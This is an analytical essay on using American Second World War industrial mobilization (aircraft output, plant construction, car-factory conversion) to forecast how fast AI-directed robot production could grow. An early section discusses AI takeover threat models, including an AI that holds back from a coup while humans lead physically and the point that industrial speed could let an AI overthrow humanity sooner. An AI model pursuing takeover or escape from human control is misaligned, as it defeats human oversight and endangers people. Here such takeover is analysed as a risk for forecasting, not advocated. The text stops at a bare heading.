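# Wartime industrial mobilization as a guide to how fast AI could expand physical production

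## Why wartime mobilization is used to forecast AI-directed production

During the Second World War, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries converted much of their civilian industry to arms production, and their output of aircraft, tanks and munitions rose many times over within a few years. Forecasters now use that episode to estimate how many times over physical output could grow in one, three or five years if an AI more capable than any human planner directed the work of willing firms or governments.

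The time horizon matters because growth compounds. An industry that doubles its output every year makes 8 times as much after three years and 32 times as much after five. One whose output grows tenfold every year makes 1,000 times as much after three years and 100,000 times after five.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow, explicitly compares robot production to wartime mobilization, when governments had car factories make planes and tanks. In the scenario, a similar conversion to robot production happens about five times faster because AIs manage every step. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the summary of an interview from September 2025, repeats the comparison and adds a stopgap in which AI coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the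 writer Benjamin Todd concludes that converted car factories might bring output to a billion robots within five years, though he says it could take much longer.

How fast AI could expand physical production matters because AI could speed up thinking before it speeds up production. A developer who has trained a capable AI can run millions of copies at once, as Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out, whereas millions of humanoid robots would take years to produce even after engineers had perfected the design. In a chapter of *AI 2027* set in February 2028, 400,000 copies of an AI think at 75 times human speed, but the robot programme still has to wait for equipment that people must buy, assemble and transport.

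An AI in that position depends on people who could switch it off. The AI in the scenario's darker ending holds back from an open coup partly because humans still lead in physical capabilities. Many routes to an AI takeover run through new physical infrastructure under AI control, so Forethought expects that faster industrial growth would, other things equal, let an AI overthrow humanity sooner. Other routes, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease, need far less industry than an army of robots does.

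Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The same head start would mean about 1.6 times the production if the economy doubled every three years, and 16 times if it doubled every six months. Whether a state's lead in AI becomes a decisive lead in arms therefore depends largely on how fast physical production grows. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, attributes the Allied victory in largest part to superior armaments production.

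### Reference classes and reasoning from the parts

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a future one to base a forecast on. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting in three steps. The forecaster first picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to yield statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project, then works out how outcomes in that class were distributed, and finally places the new project in that distribution. The forecaster does not try to predict the particular events that will affect the project.

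The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work on judgement lies behind the method, illustrated it with a story that Flyvbjerg retells. Kahneman was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that the job would take between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that the others had all taken at least seven years. He did not think this team was better than the others. The members carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

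The expert already knew the figures, but had not thought to use them while he was reasoning from the project's tasks, its staff and the obstacles he could foresee. The wartime record is attractive to forecasters because the results of past cases also reflect obstacles that nobody foresaw. The number of tanks that a country built in 1943 already reflects the strikes, the missing components and the quarrels between agencies, so a forecaster does not have to guess at each of them.

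Reasoning from the parts is especially useful where no precedent exists. Binder takes the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaces human workers with machines, and calculates how fast such an economy could reproduce itself. No historical case could supply that figure, since no economy has run without human labour. But the calculation is only as reliable as its list of inputs, and omitting a constraint will usually make it overestimate the speed.

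A reference class can also mislead. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the method may fail to predict outcomes outside all precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both problems apply to production directed by superhuman AI. Kahneman advised trying more than one class and thinking again if their statistics disagree, in remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023).

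In 2021, four years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo warned against calling every historical comparison a reference class. His essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that a reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity than an analogy does, and that people too often give analogies the credibility of reference classes. By that standard, a single sentence about car plants and tanks is an analogy. A reference class would need many cases, with figures for each.

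*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates robot production from six main cases of sudden growth in output, and then again from factories and components. The second method gives a somewhat lower estimate for humanoids. Using both methods seems sensible because they tend to fail for different reasons.

### The vocabulary of a production surge

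Mobilization means redirecting an economy's labour, plant and materials to an urgent purpose, usually by state authority. Wartime governments, for example, moved raw materials from consumer goods to weapons. A surge is a rapid rise in the output of one product or group of products, whether or not the whole economy is mobilized. The war in Ukraine set off a surge in small piloted drones, with production starting in artisan workshops and passing two million a year, by Denain and Rivière's count.

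Output can rise through conversion or new capacity. Conversion means making an existing factory produce something else, as Ford did when it switched a Louisville plant from combustion to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. New capacity means factories and machines that a firm or government builds for the purpose, such as the American synthetic rubber industry, which grew from almost nothing during four years of wartime urgency. Both have a lead time, the delay between a decision or order and the first useful output. Tesla's Shanghai factory was unusually quick, producing its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking.

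Slack is the idle workers, plant and materials that a country can put to use without taking them from other production. At the end of 1941, for example, five million Americans still had no job. A bottleneck is the input or step that limits total output. Denain and Rivière find that the bottleneck for humanoid robots is high-precision reducers, the gearing between a motor and a joint. The world makes enough of these for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year.

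Conversion usually shortens the lead time because the building, the power supply and much of the workforce are already there, but the stock of suitable factories limits how much it can raise output. Slack lets arms production grow without an equal cut in other production. Even in a country with plenty of suitable factories and slack, a shortage of one part may limit how fast production grows.

### The war economy from 1939 to 1945

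When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Britain and France declared war, but the United States stayed out. Its army had fewer than 200,000 men, and in exercises in 1939 and 1940 the troops used broomsticks for rifles and trucks for tanks. The American government had set up a War Resources Board in August 1939 to study how to mobilize industry, but the early push came from Britain and France, which placed large orders with American manufacturers.

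France fell in June 1940. By early 1941 Britain was running out of money to pay for its orders, and in March the US Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the president send munitions to other countries without payment. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 and quickly overran much of its industrial territory, while the Soviet government moved factories east by rail. Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December, and the United States entered the war.

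American civilian car production stopped in February 1942, and the car makers turned to arms. The agencies supervising mobilization took longer to settle. By Gropman's count, nearly four years passed between the War Resources Board and the last of these agencies, the Office of War Mobilization, which began work in May 1943. American arms output peaked only a few months later, in late 1943 and early 1944, when the country was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies combined. At the Tehran Conference in late 1943, Stalin put American aircraft production at 8,000 to 10,000 a month and the Soviet Union's at 3,000 at most. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan that summer, and arms production collapsed as the orders ended.

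The American expansion looks more impressive in munitions and industry than in the economy as a whole. Munitions production rose from virtually nothing and industrial output tripled, but gross national product, the value of everything the economy produced, grew by 52 per cent between 1939 and 1944, or about 9 per cent a year. Gropman denies that the expansion was a "miracle". The country had abundant raw materials, a large and skilled workforce, good transport and two oceans to keep bombers away, and he thinks it could have produced more munitions, and sooner.

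### Possible, typical, or a floor

Forecasters draw three different claims from this history, often without saying which of them they mean.

The most modest claim drawn from wartime mobilization is that production can expand at a given speed. One well-documented case can establish this if the future effort has what the past one had, such as factories that can be converted or spare workers. Denain and Rivière make this kind of claim, writing that their cases suggest such growth is physically achievable but leave open what would limit robot production and whether it could grow faster.

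In January 2025, a commenter on Todd's article *How quickly could robots scale up* proposed the war as the right comparison for a robot programme under human management. After a brief search, the commenter thought that American combat aircraft production had risen tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year, and guessed from this that robot output might go from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. But a tenfold rise followed by annual doubling would multiply output by only 80 to 160 over five years, bringing it to between 800,000 and 1.6 million robots a year. The guess is at least several hundred times higher than that. Reaching a billion would require output to grow tenfold every year, which Todd replied the wartime economy had not quite managed.

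The claim that wartime speed is typical of an industrial country trying its hardest is a larger one. To support it, a forecaster needs the whole distribution of such efforts, including the ones that disappointed, which lists of famous surges tend to leave out. Kahneman's expert could make a useful forecast because he remembered the teams that gave up. The number of independent cases is also small. Of the six that Denain and Rivière tabulate, four come from the Second World War and two from the war in Ukraine. Gropman observes, however, that Britain and the Soviet Union also performed outstandingly while under attack, and that Germany eventually raised its productivity by more than any of the Allies. The American case was therefore not an outlier among the great powers of the 1940s, which is some evidence of a typical speed, though only for large industrial states in a war for survival.

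The boldest claim is that production under superhuman direction would grow at least as fast as it did during the war. According to another comment in the same discussion, estimates that start from human achievements such as the wartime scale-up, and then raise them perhaps fivefold, "should be the lower bound" wherever superintelligence takes part at every level. This is somewhat persuasive, because human planners made serious mistakes during the war and a better planner would presumably make fewer.

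But good planning was not the only cause of the wartime pace, and an AI-directed effort might lack the others. Governments could order whole industries to change their product, and millions of people were looking for work. One comment in the discussion suggested that a car plant in 1941 may have been more like an aircraft plant than a car plant today is like a robot factory. Todd thought incentives and coordination were probably stronger during the war than they would be in a profitable market. On the other side, Denain and Rivière suggest that robots able to replace much of human manual labour might attract more capital than any wartime product did. The wartime record can serve as a floor only if the gains from better direction and stronger demand at least make up for whatever is missing. The wartime totals alone cannot show this, so the argument has to address each cause separately.

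The forecaster therefore has to work in a certain order. The first step is to decide what to measure and from what date, because aircraft, munitions and national product grew at very different rates. The next is to find the growth rates in the American and Soviet war economies and in more recent surges, and then to work out their causes: conversion, new plant, added labour, learning and central planning. The forecaster can then estimate how fast a future effort might proceed under ordinary human management. The corrections for AI come last, because a forecaster who applies them before working out the causes may well attribute to AI the speed that came from putting five million unemployed people to work. A superhuman planner might shorten the work, a shortage of idle workers and plant might lengthen it, and robots that build more robots could eventually change the rate of growth altogether.

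## Choosing what to count and when to start the clock

American factories delivered 2,141 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, 45 times as many. Over the same five years, the whole economy grew by about half. Either figure could be used to measure how fast the United States mobilized, but a forecast for robots based on aircraft deliveries would show much faster growth than one based on the whole economy.

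### The two formulas

Growth over periods of different length is easier to compare as a yearly rate. If output is Q0 at the start and Q1 after t years, the average annual multiplier is

m = (Q1/Q0)^(1/t)

The doubling time is the number of years, d, for which m^d = 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives

d = ln 2 / ln m

Military aircraft production grew 45-fold in the five years from 1939 to 1944. On average, it multiplied by 45^(1/5), or 2.14, each year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.761 = 0.91 years, or about 11 months.

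The formula uses only the first and last figures, so it doesn't show changes between them. The yearly figures below come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. Its weights are for airframes (planes without their engines) and include spare parts.

| Year | Military planes | Multiplier on previous year | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Multiplier on previous year |
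|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8 | 24.6 | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 |

Monthly aircraft output peaked in March 1944, so multiplying that year's total by the average annual growth factor of 2.14 would have overestimated 1945 output at about 206,000 planes. The armed forces were cutting their requirements by the time output slowed, so the slowdown does not show that production had reached a physical limit.

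### Planes or pounds

Counting planes treats a two-seat trainer as equal to a four-engined bomber, so Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, argued that weight was the better measure. The industry concentrated on light aircraft before 1943 and then moved to heavy bombers and cargo planes. Between January 1941 and May 1944, monthly deliveries rose ninefold by number and thirtyfold by weight. Over the whole war, trainers made up about a fifth of the planes but 5 per cent of the weight, while heavy bombers made up less than 12 per cent of the planes but more than 35 per cent of the weight.

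Counting planes can also overstate growth in output. Monthly figures in Modley (1945), in the aircraft industry's statistical handbook *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945*, show that deliveries almost doubled from 267 planes in January 1940 to 515 in September, while the weight delivered rose only from 1.6 to 1.7 million pounds. Factories were building more small planes. Trainers rose from about a quarter of deliveries in January to just over half in September, according to the monthly counts in *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the Army Air Forces' statistical digest.

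Germany's aircraft mix moved the other way, toward single-engined fighters, as bombing forced the country onto the defensive. Its aircraft output rose by just under 60 per cent by number in 1944 but only 23 per cent by weight.

The official weight series begins in 1940, so a fair comparison of measures must also start then. The four measures below cover American military aircraft production from 1940 to 1944.

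| Measure | Growth over four years | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of planes | 16 times | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Engine horsepower | 27 times | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Value in dollars | 30 times | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Airframe weight | 45 times | 2.6 | 9 months |

Extending the weight series back to 1939 requires guessing the average weight of a plane that year. Planes averaged about 4,000 pounds with spares in 1940 as a whole, and about 6,000 in January 1940, before production of trainers surged. If the 1939 average was in that range, the total weight of planes produced grew by a factor of 86 to 129 in five years. That gives an annual multiplier of 2.4 to 2.6, close to the four-year figure.

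Weight is also a flawed measure of output, because it misses improvements such as a better engine or gunsight and counts needless weight as extra production. Dollar values capture some of those improvements, but they also change with costs. A B-17 bomber cost $301,221 on average in 1939–41 and $204,370 in 1944, so a total in current dollars would count a 1944 B-17 as about two-thirds as much output as an earlier one.

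### Three starting dates

U.S. mobilization has several plausible start dates. In November 1938, President Roosevelt told his advisers that he wanted a major build-up of the air corps, according to *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (Correll, 2013), which dates rearmament itself to 1939. British and French war orders arrived in 1939 and 1940. The other obvious candidates are the fall of France in June 1940 and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The table shows the change in monthly output from each date to March 1944, when factories delivered 9,117 planes weighing 101.4 million pounds, including spares.

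| Start | Planes that month | Annual multiplier, planes | Doubling time | Annual multiplier, weight | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearmament and first orders, January 1939 | 143 | 2.2 | 10 months | – | – |
| Fall of France, June 1940 | 602 | 2.1 | 11 to 12 months | 2.7 | 8 months |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 2,429 | 1.8 | 14 months | 2.5 | 9 months |

Starting the clock at Roosevelt's meeting includes the lead time. In the year after the meeting, annual deliveries of military planes rose only from 1,800 to 2,141, or 19 per cent. A clock started at Pearl Harbor leaves out most of the preparation. By then, monthly output was already 17 times its January 1939 level, the United States was the world's largest producer of military aircraft, and airframe plants employed more than 300,000 people, up from 59,000 at the start of 1940. A forecast for a robot programme that begins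 in peacetime without such preparation should not use growth rates from the years after Pearl Harbor, when those plants and workers were in place.

The multiplier for weight hardly depends on which of the two later dates a forecaster chooses, which is another argument for using it.

A single month can be a misleading base for measuring growth. In October 1939, the first full month after war broke out in Europe, American factories delivered only 51 military planes. By March 1944, monthly output was 179 times that figure, which implies an annual multiplier of 3.2 and a doubling time of 7 months. This overstates the pace of American mobilization because October was unusually low compared with the 256 planes delivered that August and the 337 delivered that December. Using an average over three or six months as the base removes most of the problem.

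The end date also affects the measured growth rate. By Gropman's figures, the United States built 309 tanks in 1940 and about 29,500 in 1943, an annual multiplier of 4.6, close to the 4.47 that Denain and Rivière list for American tanks. But production fell by two-fifths in 1944, so the annual multiplier from 1940 to 1944 is only 2.7. Stopping at the peak makes sense for estimating what the factories could produce, since output may have fallen afterward for lack of orders. Estimating how much equipment an army would have after four years requires adding up every year's production.

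Orders and deliveries peak at different times. The value of war supply contracts awarded in the United States peaked at $65.9 billion in 1942 and had dropped to $40.7 billion by 1944, the year in which aircraft deliveries were highest. Counting contracts would date the surge about two years too early.

### Starting from almost nothing

The base effect is the large multiplier that results when output starts from almost nothing. Another way to write one year's multiplier makes the cause plain:

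m = 1 + (added output / Q0)

When Q0 is tiny, a modest increase in output produces a very large m. American factories delivered 61 heavy bombers in 1940 and 313 in 1941, an increase of 252 and a multiplier of 5.1. In 1944 they delivered 6,560 more than in 1943, and the multiplier was only 1.7, even though the increase was 26 times larger than in 1941.

The most extreme cases are single factories. Ford's Willow Run plant near Detroit delivered 24 B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Its output grew 54-fold in the first year and threefold in the next. The 54-fold increase almost entirely reflects the plant's opening late in the period.

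The same formula shows why growth rates fall even when nothing goes wrong. If a country adds the same amount of capacity each year, Q0 keeps rising while the addition stays fixed, so m falls towards 1. Keeping m constant requires ever larger additions. That can happen where an industry's output helps it expand, but bombers can't be used to build more bomber plants.

Humanoid robot production, like heavy bomber production in 1940, is growing from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They trust the ten-month doubling time of four-legged robots more, because manufacturers already make about 81,000 of those a year and it is much easier to go from a few hundred machines to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million.

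### One product and the whole economy

Gropman reports that American industrial output tripled between 1939 and 1944, an annual multiplier of 1.25 and a doubling time of a little over three years. Gross national product (GNP) rose 52 per cent over the same period, an annual multiplier of 1.09 and a doubling time of a little over eight years.

He gives no starting figure for munitions as a whole, so we can't calculate a multiplier. Growth also varied by type of munition. In 1943 the weight of aircraft produced rose 2.4 times, tank production rose by about a quarter, and deliveries of military trucks did not grow. The truck makers had reached full output a year earlier.

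Planes could multiply so much faster than the economy because they began as such a small part of it. War output equals total output multiplied by the share that goes to war, so

growth in war output = growth in total output × growth in the war share

At the peak, just over 47 per cent of American economic output went to war production, according to Correll. Suppose, for illustration, that the share in 1939 was 2 per cent. If total output that year is set at 100, war output is 2. By 1944 total output is 152, and war output is 47 per cent of that, or about 71. War output has grown about 36-fold while total output has grown about 1.5-fold, because the share going to war production has grown more than 23-fold.

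Redirection explains most of the multiplier, but growth supplied most of the additional war goods. In the same example, output for all other purposes falls from 98 to 81. Of the 69 units of extra war output, 52 match the growth of the economy and only 17 come out of other uses. These sums are rough because they combine a growth rate from one source, a share from another and an assumed starting point. They fit Gropman's observation that consumer spending rose during the war in the United States but in no other combatant country.

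Redirection is limited because war's share of output cannot exceed 100 per cent. A country that devotes 2 per cent of its output to war could in principle increase war production fiftyfold without any economic growth. At 47 per cent, it could only slightly more than double war production, even if civilians received no food, clothing or heating. Once that share can rise no further, war production can grow only about as fast as the economy. Enlarging the economy has no such limit, but it takes longer because it requires building plant and finding workers and materials.

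A single input can run short long before the economy as a whole reaches capacity. In the second quarter of 1944, aircraft, engines and propellers took 50 per cent of the aluminium used in the United States but only 0.2 per cent of the carbon steel. Diverting the rest of the aluminium could at most have doubled aircraft production. Robert Lovett, who was responsible for air matters at the War Department, had warned in January 1942 that Roosevelt's new aircraft goals would require more than 80 per cent of the country's aluminium, and he protested against the navy's use of the metal for soda fountains and lockers.

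The reducer bottleneck that Denain and Rivière found for humanoids is the same kind of ceiling. It allows 500,000 robots a year, which is 31 times the number made in 2025, or about five doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months, manufacturers would reach that limit in two and a half years. After that, humanoid production could grow only as fast as reducer production.

### What wartime GDP measures

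Real gross domestic product (GDP), like the older GNP, is meant to measure the quantity of everything an economy produces. Statisticians estimate it by adjusting spending on each kind of good for price changes. In wartime, both spending and prices are hard to interpret.

The American government controlled prices and rationed goods during the war. The official cost-of-living index rose only 4.8 per cent between April 1943 and September 1945, but controlled prices were not necessarily what buyers would have paid, and there were no new car prices to record while making cars was banned. If the index understates inflation, estimates of real growth based on it are too high.

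Tanks and bombers had no market price. The government was almost the only buyer, and it commonly paid contractors their costs plus a fixed fee. A tank entered the national accounts at roughly what it had cost to make, so a wasteful contractor would add more to measured spending than an efficient one building the same tank. As costs fell, measured output also came to depend on which year's prices were used. A B-17 delivered in 1944 counts for almost 50% more at its 1939–41 cost than at its 1944 cost.

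Partly for such reasons, estimates of wartime growth differ widely. In the US government's current series, real GDP rose about 90 per cent between 1939 and 1944, or 14 per cent a year. Gropman's figure is 52 per cent, or 9 per cent a year, for the same physical output. Even the higher estimate implies a doubling time of more than five years, so GDP grew much more slowly than aircraft production on either estimate. But wartime GDP figures are too uncertain for fine comparisons, such as whether one country's economy outgrew another's by a percentage point or two.

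### Choosing a measure and checking a quoted one

The right measure depends on what the forecast is for. For a forecast of how many robots an AI could command in three years, the growth of one favoured product is relevant, preferably by weight or some other measure of size, since a factory can raise its count by making smaller machines. For a forecast of how large an AI-run economy could become, industrial output, which grew about 25 per cent a year, is a much better guide than aircraft production, though even that rate includes the one-off gain from putting idle plants and people to work. If a forecast runs from the first question to the second, the forecaster should estimate the share of suitable factories and materials already in use, and switch to the slower rate once the rest have been redirected.

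The clock should start at the event that matches the beginning of the scenario. If the scenario begins with a political decision, the clock should start in November 1938 and include the slow first year that followed, but if factories are already tooled up, it can start at Pearl Harbor. The multiplier should appear with the starting and final quantities and the figures for each year, so that readers can see how much of the growth came from a small base.

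Comparisons of American aircraft production can easily go wrong when the first and last figures count different kinds of plane. Gropman's figures rise 16-fold, from 5,865 aircraft in 1939 to 96,379 in 1944, but the first includes civil planes, which were almost two-thirds of the 1939 total, and the second does not. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* starts from 921 warplanes in 1939, less than half the official count of military aircraft, and ends with the official 96,318 in 1944, a 105-fold increase. If 921 covers only some kinds of military plane, the 1944 figure should cover only those kinds too. The implied doubling times are 15 months for Gropman's figures, 9 for the magazine's and 11 for the official series.

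Figures for part of a year can also mislead. Bomber deliveries rose 3.4-fold between 1940 and 1941, from 1,194 to 4,115. The tables by type in *The Production Record* seem to show a 6.6-fold rise because their 1940 figure, 623 bombers, covers only July to December. The peak of almost 110,000 planes a year that the same history reports for March 1944 is one month's output multiplied by twelve, and no calendar year came near it. The 50,000 planes a year that Roosevelt called for in 1940 were a target, which critics at the time dismissed as fantasy and the factories did not reach until 1943.

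## How the United States converted and built its war plants

American industry took about three years to reach the 50,000 planes a year that Roosevelt called for in May 1940, and it spent much of that time building and equipping factories. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was directing arms production for the government, had expected it to take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. American arms production peaked about three and a half years after the fall of France.

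The work followed a rough sequence. A government placed an order, and engineers settled the design firmly enough to make tools for it. Contractors put up a building, waited for machinery, hired and trained workers, made a first unit and then slowly raised the rate of production. Many of these steps overlapped. Ford's Willow Run plant, for example, was making bomber parts before its roof was finished.

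### Orders before plants

*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, judges that British and French orders brought forward the peak of American aircraft production by as much as a year. Between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, the two countries ordered more than 1,500 planes, mostly trainers and ageing models. In April and May 1940 they ordered about 6,000 combat planes. By September 1940 Britain had taken over the French contracts and planned to buy more than 14,000 planes. The two governments had also invested $123 million in American plants by February 1941. Their orders roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the United States began its own large programme in June 1940.

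Even existing factories delivered planes slowly. France began ordering planes and engines worth $300 million in 1938, and only a third had arrived when Germany attacked in the spring of 1940. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual time from design to quantity production at roughly two years.

A dispute over profits and taxes then delayed American aircraft contracts for most of the summer of 1940. In June Congress cut the permitted profit on these contracts from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years, instead of the 16 to 20 that the law allowed, because they feared owning useless plants if the emergency ended early. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. Congress gave way in October.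 The department made up some of the lost time by letting manufacturers buy tools and materials from mid-August, before they had contracts.

Historians disagree about how much earlier planning helped. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Gearing Up Victory* traces the wartime achievement to army and navy planning that began in 1920. The air force history gives that planning much less credit. Officers had surveyed some 20,000 factories and earmarked about half for particular munitions, but the law required competitive bidding, so they could not place orders according to the survey. They had also planned for far too few planes.

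"Educational orders", small contracts that let a company practise making a weapon, were more useful. The gunmaker Winchester estimated that one such order let it begin full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner (Wanek 2026, *Arsenal in Transition*). But Congress did not fund these orders generously until 1939, and the Air Corps received none of the money before 1940.

### The Defense Plant Corporation

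Few companies or banks would risk their own money on factories that might have no peacetime use. In August 1940 the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of its main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The new corporation paid for the building and machinery, kept ownership and leased the plant to a company to run. A manufacturer that wanted to own its plant could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. It could also build under a contract in which the government repaid the cost in up to five annual instalments and then took title, unless the manufacturer chose to buy the plant.

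By February 1941, federal funding for new aircraft plants was almost ten times private funding. From 1940 to 1945, the government supplied 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants, mostly through the corporation. Wanek links the carmakers to $767 million of the $1.53 billion in facilities that the corporation financed through the War Department.

The corporation also bought machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, before any particular contractor needed them. About 200 small firms made most of the country's machine tools, and they hesitated to expand or build up stock because customers might cancel their orders. The government took over that risk by ordering tools itself. Its first large purchase, in May 1941, was worth $235 million, and its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942. Contractors could then get tools from the government's pool instead of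 placing a new order and waiting.

### Machinery, workers and a moving design

Machine tools took 6 to 12 months to arrive, and contractors often ordered them only after settling the main contract. Many tools did not yet exist, and Ford had to design 8,128 new ones to make aircraft engines. According to *The Production Record*, a bomber plant at Omaha had only half its machine tools on 1 January 1942, the date by which it was supposed to be fully equipped. The aircraft industry did not have most of its tools until the end of 1942.

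Machinery also cost more than buildings, accounting for about 61 per cent of the money invested in plant under the Army Air Forces, against 35 per cent for construction and alterations. The average lead times in *The Army Air Forces in World War II* also show how much the plants depended on machinery.

| Project | Average time to full operation |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable plane |
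| Working aircraft plant switched to another type of plane | 28 months |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
| Car engine factory converted to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
| Working aircraft plant expanded | 21 months |

Converting a car engine factory took about as long as building an aircraft engine plant from scratch, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new building took to put up. The official history still concludes that conversion was usually quicker overall, but these averages suggest that having a suitable building does not remove most of the delay. Switching a plant from one plane to another took 28 months, but this figure overstates the disruption because the plant usually kept making the old type while it prepared for the new one.

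Employment in the aircraft industry, including subcontractors, rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. So many workers left that in 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforce. Before the war, skilled mechanics had assembled each plane from the floor up and adjusted the parts as they went. Assembly lines divided the job into tasks that a newcomer could learn quickly, so the industry found enough ordinary workers. It had more trouble finding supervisors, engineers and managers. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. *The Production Record* quotes a study that lists the time needed to build up their management as one of the main limits on the speed of expansion.

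Manufacturers asked the government to freeze designs, since every change meant new drawings, tools and parts. The Air Corps considered it, but planes needed different equipment in the desert, the Arctic and over the Atlantic, and combat kept exposing weaknesses. As a compromise, factories built a standard model and separate modification centres altered it afterwards. The first centre opened in Wyoming in January 1942, and the centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Ford also made its bombers in blocks, finishing a set number to the old design while it prepared tools for the next one. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports that Ford's managers still blamed design changes for the delays at Willow Run when Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, visited in 1942 and 1943.

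### What the country had built by Pearl Harbor

By December 1941 the government had committed more than a billion dollars to aircraft plants, but none of the new combat-plane factories authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane. Production through the first year of the war depended on older factories, many with large new extensions.

Aircraft plants added most of their floor space after the start of 1941. Airframe, engine and propeller plants covered 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 and 25.5 million at the start of 1941. They covered 117 million, including glider plants, at the start of 1943 and 175 million that December.

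Four new bomber assembly plants, at Omaha, Tulsa, Kansas City and Fort Worth, show how long the delay could last. The companies signed construction contracts in February and March 1941. In December 1942 the plants were working at 20 per cent of capacity or less, and they approached full operation only late in 1943, which is close to the 31-month average. At the same pace, an assembly plant begun in January 1942 would have reached full operation in August 1944, five months after national aircraft output peaked. Plants begun after Pearl Harbor could add some planes before the peak, but peak output must have depended heavily on construction that started before the attack.

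The navy depended even more on early decisions. Cancian and colleagues point out that before Pearl Harbor, Congress had already authorized every American battleship and fleet carrier that fought in the war. Tank production had started from a much smaller base, but factories still built about 4,050 tanks in 1941.

### What the carmakers could reuse

Carmakers did little war work while they could still sell cars. Their military output was worth less than 5 per cent of their car and truck output in 1940 and 25 per cent in 1941. More than half of the 1941 military output was military vehicles and parts, which needed little conversion. Civilian business was the best since 1929, and no company would give up its place in the market unless its competitors did the same.

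The government negotiated a 20 per cent cut in car production starting in August 1941 and later deepened it to about 43 per cent for the year. Because the cut was relative to the previous twelve months' output, the companies spent those months building as many cars as they could. After Pearl Harbor, the new War Production Board banned passenger car and light truck production after 31 January 1942. The industry had finished most of its conversion by June, and according to Wanek, about 95 per cent of it was on defence production by July.

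There had been a bitter dispute over how much of the car companies' equipment could make weapons. The companies said 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could be converted, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry said half. In June 1942, about 66 per cent of the tools were in use on war work. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, later testified that the companies had given inaccurate figures, though Wanek finds no direct evidence that they did so deliberately. The 66 per cent does not exactly measure what they could have converted to aircraft, because it includes tools that went on making trucks, but the companies' estimate was still far too low.

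The most reusable assets were general-purpose tools, truck lines, and engineers who redesigned a complicated product every year. The buildings were less useful because most car plants lacked the floor area and headroom to assemble large aircraft, and tanks needed reinforced floors and a different layout. So Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new plants to make aircraft engines, while Packard converted an unused factory.

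### New plants, extensions and conversions

In October 1941 the carmakers and the government planned to do 62 per cent of the industry's defence work in new, publicly funded plants and 38 per cent in converted ones. They made this plan while civilian production continued, so it probably understates what conversion contributed after the government banned civilian production.

The best evidence for aircraft covers where final assembly took place. Twelve prewar aircraft plants, greatly enlarged, produced more than half the airframe weight the armed forces accepted from 1940 to 1944. New assembly plants produced more than 35 per cent. Conversion mattered more among suppliers. Subcontractors made about 30 per cent of the airframe weight, and nearly all of them were carmakers, some working in existing plants. Carmakers also built more than half of all aircraft engines, but most wartime engines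 came from new plants.

The mix of new and converted factories varied by product. Explosives and ammunition came almost entirely from new factories, while trucks, jeeps and many small goods came mostly from converted ones. For aircraft, the floor space that existed in January 1940 was less than 8 per cent of the December 1943 total. Aircraft production expanded mostly through new construction, using people and methods from existing industries, so a forecaster who treats it as an example of conversion will expect too much from existing factories.

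### Willow Run

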